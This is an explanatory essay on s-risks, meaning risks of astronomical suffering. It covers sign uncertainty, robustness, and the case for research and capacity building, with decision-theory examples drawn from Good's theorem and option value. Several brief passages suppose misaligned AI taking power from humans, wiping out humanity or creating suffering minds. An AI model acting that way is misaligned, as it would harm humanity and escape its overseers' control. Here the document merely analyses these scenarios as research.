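# Research and capacity building as a response to uncertainty about how to reduce s-risks

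## S-risks, sign uncertainty and what "robust" means

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Nobody can say with confidence whether many of the actions open to the small group of people working to reduce s-risks would lower the risk or raise it. One response is to put off choosing between those actions and to put money and effort into research, training researchers and building organisations. Supporters call this capacity building and expect it to be useful whichever actions turn out to be right. Critics object that it relies on guesses about the far future as much as other plans do, or that the chance to act will pass while the researchers are still preparing.

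### What s-risks are and who gives them priority

Writers on s-risks define "astronomical" suffering in two ways. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define it as an amount that is significant relative to the suffering expected in the future. Tobias Baumann's definition, quoted in Simon Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), requires that it vastly exceed all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Baumann's definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require a forecast of the future's total suffering.

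A future can contain an s-risk and still be good on the whole. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. They class it as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for events that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction can also happen with or without an s-risk. A table on the forum LessWrong gives the example of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Such an AI might wipe out humanity and cause no further suffering, or it might go on to simulate many suffering alien civilisations.

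Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) sorts the causes by intention. Incidental s-risks would be by-products of large projects, such as detailed simulations of evolution or an interstellar economy that exploits minds for computation. Agential s-risks would involve deliberate harm by a cruel or vengeful person or AI with great resources. Natural s-risks would arise without anyone causing them, as the suffering of wild animals does now. The nearest precedent is factory farming. Meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. This is decent evidence that growth and technology can multiply suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. It is weaker evidence that suffering could reach an astronomical scale, which depends on space settlement and, in many scenarios, on digital minds, whose capacity to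 suffer philosophers dispute. DiGiovanni also grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

Whether to put such unlikely but enormous harms first depends largely on one's values. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which reducing intense suffering matters much more than other goals. Some adherents accept adding suffering only if doing so also brings a much greater amount of good. Others, including negative utilitarians, hold that preventing some forms of suffering matters more than any amount of good. The Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral, can also lead to prioritizing s-risks. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, may well put survival and flourishing first if they think s-risks are improbable enough.

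DiGiovanni also has an argument for people who are undecided among these views. Moral theories disagree about what is positively valuable, but most agree that severe suffering is worth preventing, so an uncertain person might favour reducing s-risks even if no single theory they find likely ranks it first. Another reason to work on s-risks is that few people do. Only two organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, have made research on preventing them their main focus, so the best opportunities may still be open.

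### Uncertainty about size and uncertainty about sign

A donor who pays for a vaccination campaign may not know whether it will save a hundred lives or a thousand. This uncertainty about size matters when the donor compares the campaign with another one, but the donor can still judge it better than nothing. Sign uncertainty is not knowing whether an action does good or harm overall. If the result could lie anywhere between a thousand lives saved and a thousand lost, it is unclear whether acting is better than doing nothing. More effort doesn't solve this, since doubling the effort also doubles the harm if the overall effect is harmful.

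Whether preventing human extinction by AI is good or bad can depend on both facts and values. If humanity survives, it may build a good civilisation, or it may settle space and spread suffering there. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik judges that settling space would more likely increase total suffering than decrease it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor compare extinction prevention to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. The tickets are worth having only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio at which one thinks happiness makes up for suffering. If two people both expect ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering, extinction prevention looks good to the one who thinks two units are enough to compensate and bad to the one who requires a hundred. People also disagree about the expected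 ratio. Some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning) put it at a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor consider far too high. Extinction also does not guarantee an empty universe, because an AI that replaced humanity might settle space itself and cause suffering.

The same doubt applies to much more ordinary acts. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk given in Oxford, Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a secretary in the university's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The list's main effect on the far future might be slightly faster progress in AI, and if faster progress leaves less time to prepare for the dangers, the list may have made the world worse in expectation. Bostrom therefore separates the sign of a variable (whether one wants more or less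 of it) from leverage (how much one can change it), and he suggests working on the sign first. He guessed that slower progress in computer hardware would be better and thought the sign of economic growth was very difficult to tell.

### Crucial considerations

Bostrom's talk is also the usual reference for the idea of a crucial consideration, which explains why signs are so hard to settle. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn a plan's direction if the planner took it into account. For example, a hiker with a map and compass is making small adjustments, such as correcting the bearing and working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. Then the hiker notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so all the adjustments based on it are worthless.

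Such considerations can come in sequences that point in alternating directions, which Bostrom calls deliberation ladders. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction. If it is coming anyway, responsible people should develop it before irresponsible people do. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only shortens the time left to prepare. Then again, serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer because it has further to go, which is a reason to start at once. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think he has found the last one.

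He suggests that people who care about the whole future run into these reversals more often than people who want a good life for themselves, because billions of people have learned from trying to live well, but nobody has had feedback on what happens to a civilisation over billions of years. But he does not conclude that one should change course with every new argument, since someone who has already seen several such arguments should expect more, and should therefore shift their estimates by less than the newest one seems to warrant.

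### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

If undiscovered considerations could reverse a plan, it makes sense to look for plans that would survive them. People often call such plans robust, but they often use the word loosely. Bostrom called the growth of effective altruism "robustly good" in his talk, meaning roughly that it looked good in many ways. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025), Anthony DiGiovanni gives a stricter definition and credits the framework to Anni Leskelä. An action is robust to the extent that the argument for its being net positive does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. The most important of these factors are undiscovered crucial considerations about how the action could backfire. Robustness in this sense is a matter of degree, and it describes the case for an action, so a robust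 action can still turn out badly through bad luck.

DiGiovanni then distinguishes two kinds of robustness. Most actions aim to change some intermediate variable, such as the probability that humans keep control of AI. An action has outcome robustness if changing that variable in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it would move the variable as intended, without side effects that outweigh the gain.

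DiGiovanni's example of an aim that lacks outcome robustness is having humans, rather than a misaligned AI, settle space. Even someone who could reliably achieve this might not know whether it did any good, because each category covers so many possible futures and the two could differ in so many systematic ways. The comparison is even harder if we consider alien civilisations or acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents who cannot affect one another but can reason about one another's choices.

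Work on AI safety can fail on the implementation side. It might make AI companies complacent and so increase the risk of AI taking power from humans, which it was meant to reduce. Or it might reduce that risk but make another disaster more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. DiGiovanni warns that people easily mistake a plan for a robust one after checking only one of the two properties, or after checking that the plan moves its target but overlooking its other effects.

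The easier it is to tell which actions serve a goal, the harder it tends to be to tell whether achieving it would be good, as an older remark of Bostrom's about choosing goals makes clear. "Maximise expected value" is certainly the right goal, at least for a utilitarian, but it doesn't help in choosing what to do. If the goal is to get as many people as possible into one room, anyone can tell which actions help, but nobody can tell whether success would be good. Useful goals lie between these two, and each step towards what one can measure and control adds an assumption about how the goal is connected to what matters.

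### One probability or a range

How serious sign uncertainty is depends on how one represents it. On the standard account, a person's credence, or degree of belief in a claim, is a single probability. Suppose an action prevents ten units of suffering if some claim about the future is true and causes ten units if it is false. If the claim has probability *p*, the expected reduction in suffering is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. Someone who puts *p* at 0.6 expects a reduction of two units and should act. They are uncertain whether the action will actually reduce suffering, but not about the sign of its expected effect, because any single value of *p* makes that positive, negative or zero.

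Now suppose that the evidence does not support 0.6 over any other credence between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone with imprecise credences keeps the whole range. The expected reduction then runs from −4 to +4, and acting is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two are not exactly equal either, because if they were, a guaranteed bonus of one unit would make acting better. Here the bonus only moves the range to −3 to +5, which still includes zero. Imprecise credences can still favour acting. With credences between 0.55 and 0.8, the expected reduction lies between 1 and 6, so acting is better than doing nothing across the whole range.

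*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) defends ranges against a list of objections, arguing that any particular number would be arbitrary when the question concerns everything that will ever happen. On DiGiovanni's view, there is no true value within the range that more thought would reveal. Some critics reply that the reluctance to name a number is a psychological discomfort and not an argument. The dispute matters in practice because people who accept single numbers can always act on their best guess, however shaky it is, while people who accept ranges will sometimes have no best guess.

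### Capacity and three ways of responding

Capacity in this debate means knowledge, trained people, institutions and money. Knowledge includes findings about which features of AI systems make destructive conflict between them more likely. Trained people can extend or apply such findings, and institutions employ these people and keep work on a subject going when individuals leave. Saved money can pay for any of the others later. These forms of capacity differ in how easily they can be redirected. A fund can change its purpose quickly, a researcher's training suits some work better than other work, and nobody can take back a published result, even if it helps the wrong people.

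Bostrom ended his talk with advice that favours building capacity first. He recommended avoiding irrevocable steps, investing in analysis that might uncover missing considerations, and developing civilisation's ability to deliberate wisely instead of pursuing very specific goals. He thought this direction was robustly desirable but added that another crucial consideration could show it to be wrong. One reason to build capacity, given in DiGiovanni's 2023 guide, is that later generations will know more about the s-risks that threaten them, so it may be enough to leave them well placed to use that knowledge. DiGiovanni notes that we still have to identify what would help those generations reduce s-risks without hindering them or making s-risks easier to cause.

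Other people want to start now on object-level interventions, which are meant to reduce s-risks directly. Their main reason is lock-in, an event after which nobody can change some feature of the future. If the first sufficiently powerful AI could fix its goals permanently, capacity that matured afterwards would come too late. An event within the next few decades is also easier to foresee than the course of the next billion years. In a 2021 piece for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann listed priority areas for this kind of work. He left out ones likely to provoke a backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress, and warned that the most effective measures might be quite different from those on his list.

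DiGiovanni has since moved towards suspending judgment. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), and again in the 2026 defence, DiGiovanni argues that people fail to conceive of so many relevant possibilities that they have no impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other. Impartial grounds here are those that count the consequences for everyone everywhere. The argument would apply to funding research as much as to changing how companies train AI. People would still have guidance from rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion, which do not depend on adding up all consequences. DiGiovanni also allows that someone might accept much of the argument and still defend a few cautious steps, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer.

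## The case for building capacity first

People who want to start by building capacity look for actions that seem good across many possible futures, and they leave the hardest choices to people who will know more. Tomasik (2013) defended this position at length in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, which he revised until the end of 2015.

### Why unseen effects cannot be assumed to cancel

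Tomasik begins with a 2005 conversation in which a friend told him that utilitarianism doesn't work because every action has countless consequences. Tomasik replied that safer seat belts prevent injuries, and that their later effects could equally be good or bad, so those effects cancel out and the expected value stays positive.

He then imagines his 2013 self arguing with his younger self. Seat belts look harmful because the people they save go on eating meat, including over a thousand chickens each and about ten times as many fish in a lifetime. But safer cars also mean more driving and more parking lots, and paving land prevents many wild animals from living short, painful lives, which makes seat belts look good. More driving also means more greenhouse gases, which could bring political instability and reduce the chances of compromise in the far future, where the most is at stake. On the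 other hand, people who see fewer early deaths may feel less threatened and plan further ahead.

At every step the younger Tomasik counts the effects he has identified and assumes that the rest cancel out. His verdict keeps changing because it depends on where he stopped listing effects. Tomasik therefore rejects the advice to fund only interventions with hard evidence behind them, such as malaria prevention. Good evidence that a programme prevents malaria doesn't show that its total effect is good.

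Sticking to one measure doesn't help either, because the answer can still flip as more effects are counted. Tomasik imagines the Pope deciding whether to relax the Catholic prohibition on birth control, judging only by years of healthy life. Fewer people would catch HIV, but fewer would be born. A smaller population would eat fewer farmed animals, but it would also leave more land to wild animals whose lives may be mostly suffering.

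### Actions that look good in many scenarios

Tomasik's alternative is "cause robustness", or choosing causes that have broadly positive effects across a wide range of scenarios. His examples are cooperation, democracy, institutions that help opposed groups reach deals, philosophical reflection, and work that supports these causes, such as career advice for altruists. He leaves out technology and economic growth because utilitarians of several kinds doubt whether faster technological progress is good.

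This is a looser sense of "robust" than DiGiovanni's. Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, objects that looking good in many known scenarios is very different from being good in scenarios nobody has thought of. He adds that undiscovered considerations could also undermine Tomasik's judgement of which causes are robust.

Disagreements among people who reason this way suggest that Buhler is right to worry. Paul Christiano, a machine learning researcher, has argued that the case for economic progress and better information is much more robust than arguments that need a detailed picture of the future. Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 talk Tomasik discusses in his essay, thinks faster growth is very likely positive. Tomasik considers the question unresolved, and Bostrom found it very hard to tell whether growth is good or bad overall. Tomasik,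 Beckstead and Bostrom do all favour cooperation.

Beckstead lists four robustly positive goals: coordination, good motives, individual capability and access to information. Tomasik accepts the first two but hesitates over the others, because capable and well-informed people can create dangers faster as well as protect against them. His hesitation matters here because skill and knowledge are much of what people mean by capacity. He would put wisdom and compromise ahead of economic and technological growth, and would have work on ethical and social questions move faster than purely technical work.

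### Leaving hard questions to better-informed successors

Tomasik describes much of this as "punting" the hard questions to future generations. He compares people who act on present knowledge alone with Socrates trying to find out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could not have answered it, but he could have encouraged people to think, and their successors eventually developed the physics needed to do so. Discoveries about the mind, infinity or ethics might change our view of what to do just as radically.

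He does not conclude that everyone should work on general matters. Someone who studies how to reduce the suffering of wild animals now may also make people more cautious about spreading wildlife to other planets. Small, concrete projects can inspire more people than talk of a grand aim. He also values variety in research, because insights and tools from one science often transfer to others. He would rather have 1,000 papers on future suffering plus 1,000 on dung beetles than 1,001 papers on future suffering.

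Research may even help with considerations that nobody has found yet. Tomasik illustrates this with Andrew, a boy who sees needles at a blood drive and scores giving blood at −1. He later learns that it saves lives (+3), becomes an ecologist who worries about the environmental impact of the people saved (−5), comes to care about the animals that people harm (−2), decides that human activity prevents a great deal of suffering in the wild (+10), and notices the time that donating takes (−1). The running total goes from −1 to 2, −3, −5, 5 and 4. The five discoveries average +1, but the standard error, which measures how far off that average may be, is 2.6, so Andrew has almost no idea whether the next discovery will favour giving blood. With a hundred discoveries of the same average and spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 and he could be more confident.

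This works only if future discoveries resemble past ones. Tomasik admits that later discoveries might be larger, because each has to outweigh everything before it. Magnus Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, pointed out to him that new considerations may also change the values used to score them and depend on one another in complicated ways. Both problems are serious for s-risks, where the considerations range from the ethics of population size to the behaviour of alien civilisations.

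### The charge of risk aversion

Tomasik argues that taking a step back to learn more is often the better bet, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. On many concrete questions, he says, an action is about as likely to harm as to help, so its expected value is close to zero. He is replying to the objection that people who favour robust causes simply dislike the chance of doing harm and so give up riskier plans with more upside. A theorem about free information makes a version of his claim precise.

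Tomasik points out that a truly risk-averse altruist would do something different, such as playing chess with the residents of an old people's home. This almost certainly does some good and no harm, but it doesn't do the most good in expectation. Nor does spending everything on one specific forecast of the far future. He concedes that people's work can become too general, and thinks altruists should sometimes press ahead with unpopular ideas, such as concern for wild animals, without waiting for society to accept them.

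The reply addresses the objection about attitudes to risk, but it leaves open whether promoting wisdom and cooperation has positive expected value. Someone who doubts that it does has no reason to prefer it to any other gamble.

### Related arguments

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom compared someone trying to improve the far future to a chess player. Players can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and judge the resulting position by general features, such as how many pieces they have and how safe the king is. Bostrom suggested that altruists might judge civilisation's position in a similar way, by its wisdom, its level of peace and cooperation, and the order in which it develops technologies. On this view, altruists can improve that position without knowing the exact steps that lead to a good outcome. But chess masters learned how much each feature is worth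 from many finished games, and altruists lack that kind of feedback.

Bostrom recommended building civilisation's capacity, with less emphasis on its powers and more on its propensity to use them well. This was one of several remedies that he thought people might try "a little bit of". Another was to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. He also suggested giving more weight to nearer and more convenient goals for as long as one's altruistic reasoning keeps reversing itself. Someone who takes this last suggestion might spend less on capacity building and more on helping people now, or on personal aims.

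Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a similar argument for strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most in our choices. In section 4.4 of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that someone who is unsure of every direct intervention can still fund research into which ones would work, or save money until better opportunities appear. Critics who say we know too little to improve the far future must then show that these options have no expected benefit either. MacAskill has since similarly advised people acting under uncertainty to take robustly good actions, build up options, learn more and avoid causing harm.

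Christiano adds a reason for distrusting specific plans. If a plan depends on a chain of claims, it fails when any one of them is false. Five independent claims that are each 80 percent likely are all true only about a third of the time. General aims usually depend on fewer such claims. But a failed plan can still change things, and counting claims does not measure a plan's side effects, which may be just as large for a simple plan.

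### Capacity building by suffering-focused groups

These writers mostly have a wiser civilisation in mind, but people who work on s-risks usually mean something narrower by capacity building. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) sees a strong case for making it a main priority, because so much is uncertain about the future and how to influence it. He wants to leave compassionate people of the future better placed to reduce suffering. This means building a community that knows and cares about the subject, keeping it stable over the long term, giving it healthy social norms, connecting it with influential outsiders and learning more about how to reduce s-risks. He thinks it would be a mistake simply to convince as many people as possible.

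The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic plan* sets out much the same programme, which it calls "capacity building over long timescales". The centre intends to share its findings with the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements and hopes they will act on them. It also wants to reach people who do not fully share its views.

One reason to build capacity first is that some s-risks are probably still unknown. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, a discussion of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), compares our position to that of people in ancient Greece, who could not have conceived of nuclear war. People can't design an intervention against a danger they can't conceive of, but they can prepare others to recognise it later. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 50 people working on s-risks worldwide according to *S-risks*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000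 Hours. 80,000 Hours also knew of fewer good openings in this field than in the problems it ranks highest, which is a reason to do research that might reveal more.

According to Rozas, Baumann considers capacity and movement building sound options in his book but pays more attention to moral advocacy, especially widening the circle of beings whose interests people take seriously. He also discusses political reforms that might make conflict less likely, such as replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones.

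How much to leave to successors also depends on how long they will have. According to Baumann's 2021 essay, moral advocacy is more urgent if a lock-in is near. In *How can we influence the long-term future?* (2019), he guessed that history had a less than 50 percent chance of reaching a permanent state within 1,000 years, assuming no extinction. He was also sceptical that advanced AI was imminent, so his reason for patience is much weaker for readers who now expect it within decades. But Baumann also expects values to change many times before a distant lock-in, and a community founded to reduce suffering might not keep that aim for even a century.

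### The altruist of 1800

To support his trust in broad aims, Tomasik imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of most modern economics, physics, biology or probability theory. This person would almost certainly fail to pick a specific issue that matters centuries later, but might guess that world peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom are important. Tomasik thinks that promoting these may have been close to the best thing the altruist could do. He doubts that we can pick specific issues more than a few decades ahead much better than people could then, so he infers that the same broad aims may be among our best options too.

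The claim about specific bets is the stronger half of the argument. Baumann goes further, arguing that an altruist in 1700 would have struggled to alter the outcome of the industrial revolution even if he had known what was coming. Christiano has asked whether any message to people in 1700 would have made history likely to go better, and Wiblin and Harris (2019), who introduce his interview on the subject, think there probably is one. But the sender of such a message would know how history turned out, and neither the altruist of 1800 nor we can get advice from someone who knows the future.

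DiGiovanni accepts that the past success of broad aims is some evidence for them but considers it weak. Peace and reflection would have helped people over the following two centuries because human welfare still depended mainly on economic and social forces acting on human biology, which had not changed much. But the welfare of all sentient beings over cosmic time may depend on quite different things, such as how superintelligent AIs settle space.

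Whether the strategy succeeded also depends on the goal used to judge it. Philosophical reflection did well if the goal was human welfare over a century or two, but modern philosophy was a disaster if the goal was to save immortal souls. Today's altruists also aim at welfare in this world, but the stakes of their goals are enormous, like those of saving souls. DiGiovanni sees no obvious way to decide which similarity should count.

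Reflection and stability have a mixed record even for life on Earth. Nobody knows how the last two centuries would have gone without the reflection that Tomasik recommends, and some dictators drew on ambitious philosophical ideas about utopia. Long periods of stability helped make factory farming possible, and people who count animals equally could reasonably conclude that total suffering grew. For suffering-focused readers, this is the more damaging objection, because they usually count animals and can accept it without believing anything about superintelligence.

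A defender could reply that weak evidence is still better than none. Someone who uses single probabilities can use a good historical record to break a tie. But the record may not help someone with imprecise credences, because a small bonus for it can leave the range of expected effects on both sides of zero.

Better historical evidence would help both sides. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney called for a more systematic collection of past attempts to influence the future more than a century ahead. Until someone assembles one, the altruist of 1800 is a single imagined case whose aims Tomasik chose with hindsight.

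### Whose values a wiser future would serve

Tomasik expects future people to be intelligent, but he thinks the biggest danger in leaving hard questions to them is that they may not care about what we care about. This is a pressing problem for negative utilitarians, because most people disagree with them and may always do so. A wiser and more capable civilisation might settle more of space in pursuit of happy lives, and so produce more suffering than a foolish civilisation that never left Earth.

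He gives two reasons for thinking that a wiser future is still probably good by negative utilitarian standards. First, more sophisticated people may empathize more with the negative utilitarian position, since they will see that those who hold it have brains much like their own, and may come to care somewhat more about suffering. Second, even people who don't change their values should see that compromise serves them better than conflict, and so make concessions to the minority. He compares this to democracy, which in expectation is better for everyone, including minorities, than rule by a randomly chosen dictator.

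The appeal to empathy is the weaker of the two. People can understand a moral view thoroughly and still reject it, as many philosophers reject negative utilitarianism. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, expects altruistic values to gain influence, but altruists who weigh happiness against suffering differently would still want different futures.

Compromise is more promising, but whether it makes a wiser future better depends on how likely a less wise civilisation is to survive and spread. Suppose a negative utilitarian scores the majority's ideal future at −100 and an empty universe at 0. If the majority agrees to prevent a fifth of the suffering, the score rises to −80. Now suppose wisdom also makes civilisation more likely to survive and spread. A less wise civilisation that doesn't compromise and spreads half the time has an expected score of −50. A wiser one that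 compromises but spreads nine times out of ten has a worse expected score, −72. Tomasik largely avoids this result because he assumes that humanity will develop artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level abilities, regardless of his wishes. He thinks it would probably be better from a suffering-focused perspective if it did not. If expansion into space is likely either way, the comparison is closer to −100 against −80, and the wiser future is better.

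Baumann rejects the idea that such calculations could justify making human extinction more likely. He says this would be clearly wrong even for someone who would prefer extinction to what lies ahead, because it would be extremely hostile to people with other values. The resulting polarisation and conflict would also make s-risks more likely.

Concessions will also be easier to win on some s-risks than on others. There is broad agreement that s-risks are worth reducing if, as *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* puts it, all else is equal. That condition nearly holds for suffering that would come from war, extortion or sadism, which most people want to prevent anyway. But when the suffering is a by-product of something the majority wants, such as cheap labour by digital minds, even a wise majority might fully understand the minority's objection and decide that meeting it would mean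 giving up too much.

The suffering-focused minority also has to be present to bargain, which is a reason for its members to build up their own community, as Baumann proposes, as well as trying to make everyone wiser. They could also try to change the majority's values. Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, doubts that this is a reasonable goal and thinks that lasting changes in social values would not be particularly desirable even if altruists could bring them about. Baumann disagrees because he thinks the values of future decision-makers are arguably the most fundamental influence on how the future goes. But he notes that advocacy can provoke a backlash, and that promoting suffering-focused ethics risks a zero-sum contest with people who want something else. Tomasik grants that his case for promoting wisdom and peace is weaker for people with unusual values than for the majority.

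## When learning first is better than acting, and when it is not

Tomasik's view that stepping back to learn is often worthwhile has an exact counterpart in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who will use it well. The proof relies on several conditions that research on s-risks often fails to meet.

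### A study before a doubtful intervention

Suppose again that an action prevents ten units of suffering if some claim about the future is true and causes ten units if it is false. A group gives the claim a probability of 0.5, so acting at once has an expected value of 0, the same as doing nothing. The group could instead pay for a study that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and act only if the study supports the claim.

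The study gives a favourable result half the time. When it does, there is a 70 percent chance that the action does good, so the expected value of acting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. When the result is unfavourable, the group does nothing and gets 0. The expected value of the study is therefore half of 4, or 2. If the study uses resources worth 1, the group's expected net gain is 1.

The group can still do harm after the study. There is a 15 percent chance that the study wrongly favours the action and the group causes ten units of suffering, a 35 percent chance that the group prevents ten units, and a 50 percent chance that it does nothing. If it acted without the study, it would do harm half the time. A study that is right 90 percent of the time would be worth 4 units, and one that is never wrong would be worth 5, so no study that bears on this action alone is worth more than 5.

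### Good's theorem

The table below restates the example in a form that also contains the general proof. Each entry is the probability of a result, here one half, multiplied by the expected value of a choice given that result.

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice in each column | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Someone who decides without the study has to pick a single row, "Act" or "Do nothing", and accept its total. Someone who sees the result first can pick the best entry in each column. Now take whichever single row has the highest total. In every column, the best entry is at least as large as that row's entry, because that row's entry is one of those on offer. So when we add up the columns, the person who looks first gets at least as much as the person who doesn't. The argument works for any number of choices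 and any number of possible results. If *f(j, k)* is the entry for choice *j* and result *k*, then

Σₖ maxⱼ *f(j, k)* ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f(j, k)*.

As Bradley and Steele (2016) put it in *Can free evidence be bad?*, the average of the maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. Others saw this before I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes a neglected forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher. Frank Ramsey had already sketched another in a note he never published.

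Learning first is better than deciding now only if some result would change the decision. If a study is right 70 percent of the time, a group that starts with a probability of 0.8 would act even after an unfavourable result, which would lower its probability to about 0.63. The study would be worthless to this group even if it cost nothing. It would also be worthless at any other starting probability above 0.7 or below 0.3. Between those limits, the gain is largest at 0.5. At 0.6, acting at once is worth 2, and the study raises this to 3.

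This strengthens the case for research on s-risks, because study is most useful where the sign of an action's effect is most in doubt. *Value of information*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, adds that information is usually more valuable when beliefs are less resilient, meaning that new evidence would shift them more. If two people both assign a claim a probability of 0.5, one after decades of study and the other after five minutes' thought, the second has more to gain from research.

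### When the chance to act may not last

The example so far assumes that the group can still act when the study ends. Let *w* be the probability that it can. The group pays for the study either way, so the net value is 2*w* − 1, and the study is worth buying only if *w* is above 0.5. If *w* is 0.4, the group would lose 0.2 on average, so doing nothing would be better.

The required value of *w* depends on how promising the action looked at first. For a group that starts at 0.6, acting at once is worth 2, and studying first is worth 3*w* − 1. Studying first therefore equals acting only if the chance to act is certain to survive, and any risk of losing that chance makes acting better. A group that leans modestly towards an intervention may have good reason not to wait, even though the same study would be worthwhile for a group with no leaning.

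A quick study can also be better than a careful one. Suppose the careful study is worth 2 if the group can still act on it, uses resources worth 1, and leaves a 60 percent chance of still being able to act. Its net value is 0.2. A rougher study that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth 1 if the group can act on it. If it uses resources worth 0.3 and leaves a 90 percent chance of being able to act, its net value is 0.6.

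Some findings, however, bear on more than one decision. If the careful study were equally informative about a second intervention with the same stakes, its net value would be 4*w* − 1, and *w* would only have to exceed 0.25 for the study to be worthwhile. Much of the argument for building capacity, rather than commissioning one study at a time, is that it can inform several decisions. A trained researcher or a good model of how AI systems come into conflict may be useful for many later choices, including some that nobody has yet listed. This advantage disappears if one event, such as a lock-in, soon ends all the chances to act. People can accept the same theorem and still disagree about *w* because they disagree about how long the chance to act will last.

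### Option value and irreversible choices

In the study example, a group buys information. Sometimes information arrives with time, and then it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Economists usually call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, or simply option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a version with two periods. The owner of a tract of wild land can develop it now or leave it alone. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more developed or wild in the second period, but everyone will know when that period starts. An owner who develops now has to live with the outcome, while an owner who waits can choose the better use. If *D* and *W* are the second-period values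 of developed and wild land, the option value is

E[max(*D*, *W*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*W*]),

where E stands for the expected value. This is Good's inequality again, so option value is never negative. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, overlooked it by putting averages in place of the uncertain future benefits.

The result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, so it supports Tomasik's reply to the charge of risk aversion. Someone who would take any gamble with a positive average payoff still has a reason to delay an irreversible step if they will learn something in the meantime.

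The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest to show how much waiting to learn can be worth. If the forest's ecological value turns out to be high, waiting and then preserving it brings 320. If the value turns out to be low, waiting and then preserving it brings 60, while waiting and then converting the land to farming brings 140. An owner who waits would therefore end up with 320 or 140, which averages 230 if high and low are equally likely. Deciding today to preserve the forest for ever is worth only 190. Immediate conversion to farming can still be the best choice if its early benefits are large enough to bring its total value above 230. An analyst who ignored the possibility of waiting would have approved it at anything over 190.

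Fisher also explains that postponing a decision has value only if one learns by waiting, and that learning has value only if one is still free to decide. The OECD chapter argues more generally that there is nothing to gain from delay if further information can't resolve one's ignorance. This may be true of some questions about s-risks. Waiting twenty years will probably show whether AI companies train their systems in ways that make conflict between the systems likely, but it may not show whether a universe settled by humans would contain more suffering than one settled by aliens.

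Option value also supports some kinds of capacity much better than others. Saved money is like the undeveloped land. Publishing findings, training people in one approach and recruiting thousands of supporters are more like developing it. These activities might themselves do more harm than good, so someone who wants to keep options open has a reason to delay them too.

A group seldom has to choose between acting fully and not acting at all. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, but also that some of his conclusions need modifying when an owner can develop part of a piece of land. A group working on s-risks can likewise try an intervention on a small scale, for example by asking one AI developer to change one training practice. If the group can only find out whether an intervention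 works by trying it, waiting teaches it nothing, and a small trial that it can stop is better than either waiting or full commitment.

Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD chapter describes this problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but governments that wait for better science may permanently lose the chance to prevent the warming that occurs in the meantime. An s-risk group faces the same conflict when a lock-in is possible, because acting early may also lock in a mistake.

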